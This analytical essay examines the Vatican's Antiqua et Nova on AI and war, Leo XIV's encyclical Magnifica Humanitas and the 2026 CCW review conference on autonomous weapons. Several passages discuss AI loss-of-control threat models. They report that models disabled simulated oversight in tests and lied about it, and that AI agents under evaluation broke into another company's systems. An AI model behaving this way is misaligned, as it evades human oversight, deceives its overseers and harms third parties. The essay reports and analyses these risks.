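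The two dangers could also combine. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money. The fleets grow to tens of millions, too many for people to command, so AI systems take over almost all control. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by encoding stricter defence policies into the drones. Conflicts then escalate automatically, and the machines keep fighting even as people die out. This scenario comes closest to the dicasteries' sequence because it begins with an arms race and ends with weapons beyond human oversight. But it comes with no estimate of its likelihood, and it requires governments to keep surrendering control as the danger grows.

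The Note treats advanced AI mainly as a religious problem. Paragraph 104 describes artificial general intelligence as hypothetical, reports the optimism of some scientists and futurists about it, and warns that people may turn to AI in search of meaning. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to substitute an artefact for God, and concludes that humanity would really be worshipping itself and would become enslaved to its own work. Neither paragraph mentions extinction, so the Note discusses the most capable AI separately from the danger that researchers most associate with it.

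The dicasteries write in paragraph 104 that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. This complaint is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions. They distinguish this from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. The dicasteries treat ceding control as a spiritual failing, and researchers would add that it also gives a misaligned system more opportunities to do harm.

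### Misuse and "theoretical risks"

Paragraph 102 of Antiqua et Nova describes the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions as a "more immediate and pressing" concern than AI's "theoretical risks". It argues that AI's future capabilities are unpredictable, but that history has already shown how people abuse power. A footnote quotes Pope Francis's worry that sophisticated weapons will end up in the wrong hands and facilitate terrorist attacks or attempts to destabilise legitimate governments.

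The ranking also follows from the dicasteries' view of AI as a tool that extends human power, which implies that any evil it does must begin with a person. But a system can escape control without being morally responsible. The agent that ignored the coin was not malicious, and neither were its trainers. The dicasteries acknowledge in paragraph 3 that AI can make certain choices autonomously and find solutions its programmers did not foresee. Human atrocities are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about a kind of system that has never existed before.

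The growth of armed drones outside regular armies supports the concern about misuse. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI, so the figures show how quickly criminals adopt a useful weapon rather than what autonomy has added. They expect AI to increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed. Physical obstacles would still limit how many people an attack could kill.

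The evidence in Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 assessment, all published before December 2025, supported the dicasteries' ranking. Criminals and groups associated with states were already using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control was a more distant risk because AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether, although models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and made false statements about it afterwards.

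The gap narrowed during 2026. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report that lists malicious use and the lack of reliable control together as possible routes to catastrophe, without ranking them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science offers no guarantee against a catastrophe, whether AI causes it by itself or malicious people use AI to cause it. Bengio also chaired the February assessment, so the two bodies are not entirely independent.

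AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presents the panel's findings on the incident. According to Bengio, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

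The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that today's training may give AI agents their own goals, and that the agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Because people stopped the incident, it would not count as loss of control in the stricter sense that Bengio and colleagues use, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The panel's annual reports exclude military uses of AI, so its work is not an assessment of autonomous weapons.

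The dicasteries' ranking still holds if "immediate" refers to the harm people are suffering now, because misuse has many documented victims. But "theoretical" no longer describes the risk of losing control very well. Whether misuse is also more pressing depends on how likely and how severe each danger is, and the dicasteries estimate neither. For example, a hypothetical 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could exceed the expected deaths from a much more likely attack. Bengio and colleagues also warn that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation, so governments that wait for the danger to become immediate may start too late.

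### What paragraph 103 rules out

In paragraph 103, Antiqua et Nova opposes every use of technology that "inherently" threatens life and dignity. For AI in weapons more generally, it asks only for strict ethical scrutiny, which implies that some military uses can pass.

Much depends on the word "inherently", which Antiqua et Nova does not define. A weapon that chooses which people to kill presumably qualifies, given paragraph 100, while software that schedules army truck repairs does not. Systems that propose targets for a person to approve, or that advise leaders during a crisis, are harder to classify. They may threaten life only when people misuse them, in which case they would be subject to scrutiny rather than prohibition. But the dicasteries do not specify who should carry out the scrutiny, by what standard, or whether a government may review its own weapons. Two rival states could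 each approve their own systems and continue the arms race described in paragraph 99.

Paragraph 103 also does little to address the danger that most worries the researchers in paragraph 101. A general-purpose AI model that a company builds for office work or science is not an armament, and its purpose does not inherently threaten life. If such a model became dangerous because its developers could no longer control it, neither the prohibition nor the scrutiny of weapons would have applied to it during development.

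## How the Note was received and what followed

Two of the earliest headlines about *Antiqua et Nova* took a phrase from paragraph 40, which is outside the paragraphs on war. There the dicasteries write that people can direct AI, like anything else they make, towards good or bad ends, and that "the shadow of evil also looms here", as it does wherever humans have decisions to make. By evil they mean a wrong human choice. SPZH's *Vatican declares artificial intelligence carries a 'shadow of evil'* (2025), a story on an Orthodox Christian news site, attributed the evil to the technology itself and tied the phrase to disinformation. Daily Sabah's headline, *'Shadow of evil' AI can undermine foundations of society*, makes the same mistake, although the Turkish newspaper's story quotes the full sentence.

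The Daily Sabah headline exaggerates a second passage. The dicasteries' warning about the foundations of society concerns fake media that people make with AI, not AI in general. Neither headline presents the Note as finding that AI threatens human survival. Both stories misspell the title as "Antica et nova", so they probably drew on the same news agency's report, and the phrase they share may reflect one journalist's reading.

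Other outlets kept closer to the text. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) carried a story with an accurate headline, *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, and the Church Times, an Anglican weekly, printed the sentences leading up to the mention of the shadow. *The Vatican calls for AI guidelines that preserve human intelligence*, from the Australian broadcaster SBS, correctly credited the document to the Vatican's doctrine and culture offices and described it as expanding on what Francis had already said. It mentioned warfare in its first sentence, but as one end of a range that ran to healthcare, which fairly reflects how little of the document concerns war.

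Catholic commentary also started from the nature of AI. In *AI*, a column in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, Andrea Tornielli (2025) argued that the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading because AI performs tasks but cannot think. Tornielli is the editorial director of the Vatican's communications department, so his column is closer to an official explanation than to a review, and it shows which part of the Note the Vatican wanted readers to remember. The ranking of dangers in paragraph 102 rests on the same view of AI as a tool. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, placed the Note in a discussion that popes and Vatican offices had been having for several years.

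### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Almost sixteen months after the Note was published, Leo XIV incorporated its teaching into an encyclical, a more authoritative document. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and the condition of workers. The choice of date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a comparable social upheaval.

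The Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* calls Leo's encyclical the first to focus extensively on AI, the first by an American, the first by a mathematician and the first written in English. The original language matters for a close reading of the passages on weapons. A translator chose "proper human control" for the English versions of the G7 address and the Note, but if Leo's text began in English, its adjectives for human control are his own.

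In paragraph 197, which discusses war, Pope Leo cites paragraphs 99 and 103 of *Antiqua et Nova*. This direct citation is the best evidence that the Note influenced anyone, though its influence is hard to separate from that of Francis, whom paragraph 99 quotes.

Leo's teaching in paragraph 197 of his encyclical has an encyclical's authority, but the passages of the Note he cites there keep the authority they already had, and the forecast of an arms race does not become doctrine. He does not cite paragraph 101 of the Note, where the dicasteries discuss existential risk, so the citation gives that warning no added authority.

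Leo's most quoted addition is the call in paragraph 110 to "disarm" AI. He seems to mean more than removing AI from weapons. He had used the word figuratively since the first days of his papacy in May 2025, when he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square a peace that was "unarmed and disarming" and then asked journalists to disarm their words. On this reading, a company that uses AI to dominate people could need disarming even if it never sells to an army. This broad meaning suits an encyclical but would not help a diplomat draft a prohibition. Leo later addressed that problem by attaching the word to a specific request.

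Paragraph 192, in which Leo calls just war theory "outdated" but keeps the right of self-defence, was more controversial. Albert, the security scholar who defends responsible military AI, objected that the theory's conditions could still restrain how governments use the technology.

The objection also has some force against the Note. The dicasteries take the principle of last resort from the Catechism, which lists four conditions for using force and describes them as the traditional elements of "just war" doctrine. If those conditions were obsolete, the argument in paragraph 99 that autonomous weapons undermine the principle of last resort would lose its basis. Yet Leo cites paragraph 99 with approval five paragraphs after calling just war theory outdated.

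The two passages are consistent if Leo is rejecting the use of the theory to justify wars, but not the limits it places on defence. Francis had already questioned this use in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, where he wrote that governments can easily present almost any war as defensive or humanitarian. He also argued that new technologies had given war an uncontrollable power to destroy civilians, so its risks would probably always outweigh its supposed benefits. For these reasons, he found it very difficult to invoke the theory's old criteria today.

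A defender of Leo could likewise answer Albert that the conditions are strict as written, but the government that applies them is usually the one that wants to fight. This answer is incomplete, because a government can abuse the language of self-defence just as easily. A state under attack still needs something like the old conditions to decide how much force is too much.

### Leo XIV's appeals

Leo raised the Note's concerns in speeches and messages before and after the encyclical, though he did not always draw on it. In June 2025 he warned that people could misuse AI for selfish gain or to "foment conflict and aggression", which is close to paragraph 102 of the Note. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he complained that political and military leaders were increasingly leaving decisions about life and death to machines. In September 2026 he told UNESCO, the UN's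 cultural agency in Paris, that AI must not become another "instrument of domination and injustice".

The press sometimes made these warnings more dramatic. The Pakistani newspaper The News International published *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) the day before the Paris speech. The article described a threat to human dignity and global stability from autonomous warfare and unbridled automation, which is serious but far short of an apocalypse.

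The most specific appeal came from Pope Leo XIV on 30 October 2026, at a conference on AI in the Vatican. The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, summarises his demands as international supervision, clear responsibilities and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI must be "disarmed" and encouraging the states about to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

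In the Note, the dicasteries asked for a prohibition on *use* and named no forum, whereas Leo spoke of banning the weapons themselves and addressed the governments that could negotiate a ban. But taking "steps toward" a ban commits a government to very little at first.

He also required "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force. The encyclical used "self-aware" instead of "informed", and the plainer word helps to explain what "self-aware" meant. "Oversight" is looser than "control", though, because a commander can oversee a system without deciding on each attack.

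Some of what Leo said also applies to general-purpose AI, which paragraph 103 mostly does not address. He argued that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control, and that people must sometimes reject an application of AI altogether. An AI developer could apply that standard to a model long before any army showed an interest in it. Silverman discusses the appeal alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Leo's concern about control overlaps with Coxon's, but Leo's reasoning does not depend on a prediction of extinction.

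Leo also rejected legal personhood for AI systems, because it could leave victims facing "a faceless entity" with no responsible human behind it. He agrees with the Note that only persons can bear moral responsibility, and he draws a legal conclusion from this. On weapons, he recalled Francis's G7 address as a precedent. The Note had taken its demand for a ban from that address, so Leo could have reached the same position without the Note.

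### The Geneva review conference

The meeting Leo had in mind was the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened on 16 November 2026. States had prepared for it since 2023, when they told an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a draft called the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

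Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 42, because the two earlier figures count states willing to negotiate from one particular draft, while the 98 are states that want a binding instrument of some kind. Even so, the CCW has 128 parties, and news reports from the conference agree that a majority favoured binding rules.

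Crediting the Vatican with that majority would be a mistake, because the expert group's mandate is more than a year older than the Note. So is the joint call for prohibitions and restrictions by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, which dates from 2023. When they renewed it in August 2026, they warned that machines were close to targeting humans autonomously and criticised weapons "that make it easier to wage war". The Note makes the same argument in paragraph 99, but the resemblance shows only that they agree. A decade of disarmament debate could as easily have influenced the Vatican.

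Under the CCW's consensus rule, a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the talks in detail and makes no secret of wanting a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Later in the week the proposed mandate for future talks grew weaker with almost every draft:

| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
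| Thursday evening | Same proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
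| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

About a dozen states had wanted to finish within one year instead of two. Russia, by contrast, reportedly objected even to the two o'clock text because it included the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final version contains neither term.

For those who wanted a ban, the change of verb was a smaller defeat than the loss of "protocol" and of any reference to prohibitions. Diplomats have used "elaborate" in mandates that produced treaties. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But the Geneva text, unlike the cybercrime mandate, specifies only an instrument, which could turn out to be a political declaration.

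Journalists read the result in opposite ways. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put the agreement in its headline but reported that opposition from arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had diluted it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, quotes the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, who expects the next two years to clarify which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which it allows states to regulate. Løvold thinks the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards binding rules.

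Both readings have some merit. States have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, and have given themselves two years to do it, but they have not agreed that it will prohibit anything.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly explained his objection by saying that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This does not explain why Moscow took that view, but the Russian and US governments had both given the expert group fuller reasons for their positions years earlier. In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that greater autonomy could make weapons more accurate and spare civilians, and that states should encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising or banning it. Russia maintained in 2019 that existing humanitarian law already covered these weapons and needed no additions.

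In paragraph 100, the dicasteries answer neither the American nor the Russian argument on its own terms. The American argument resembles Arkin's, which they can reject only on principle. The Russian argument is about law, but the dicasteries make a moral claim that could be true whether or not existing law reflects it. A government that rejects their account of moral judgment has little reason to change its vote.

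The outcome disappointed campaigners. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that it lacked the urgency the technology requires. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both autonomous weapons and the risk of human extinction from AI, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussion for years. The institute is a natural ally of the dicasteries, which join the same two concerns in paragraph 101. But Tegmark's complaint was about the CCW's consensus rule, and he would have had the same reason to make it if the Note had never been published.

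Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. One possible route is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three. Willing states could also write a treaty on their own, as they did for landmines in 1997 after the CCW had failed to ban them.

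The Holy See has joined treaties of that kind before, including the conventions against landmines and cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined any of these three. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and shrink its market, but it does less to stop an arms race while rivals stay outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.
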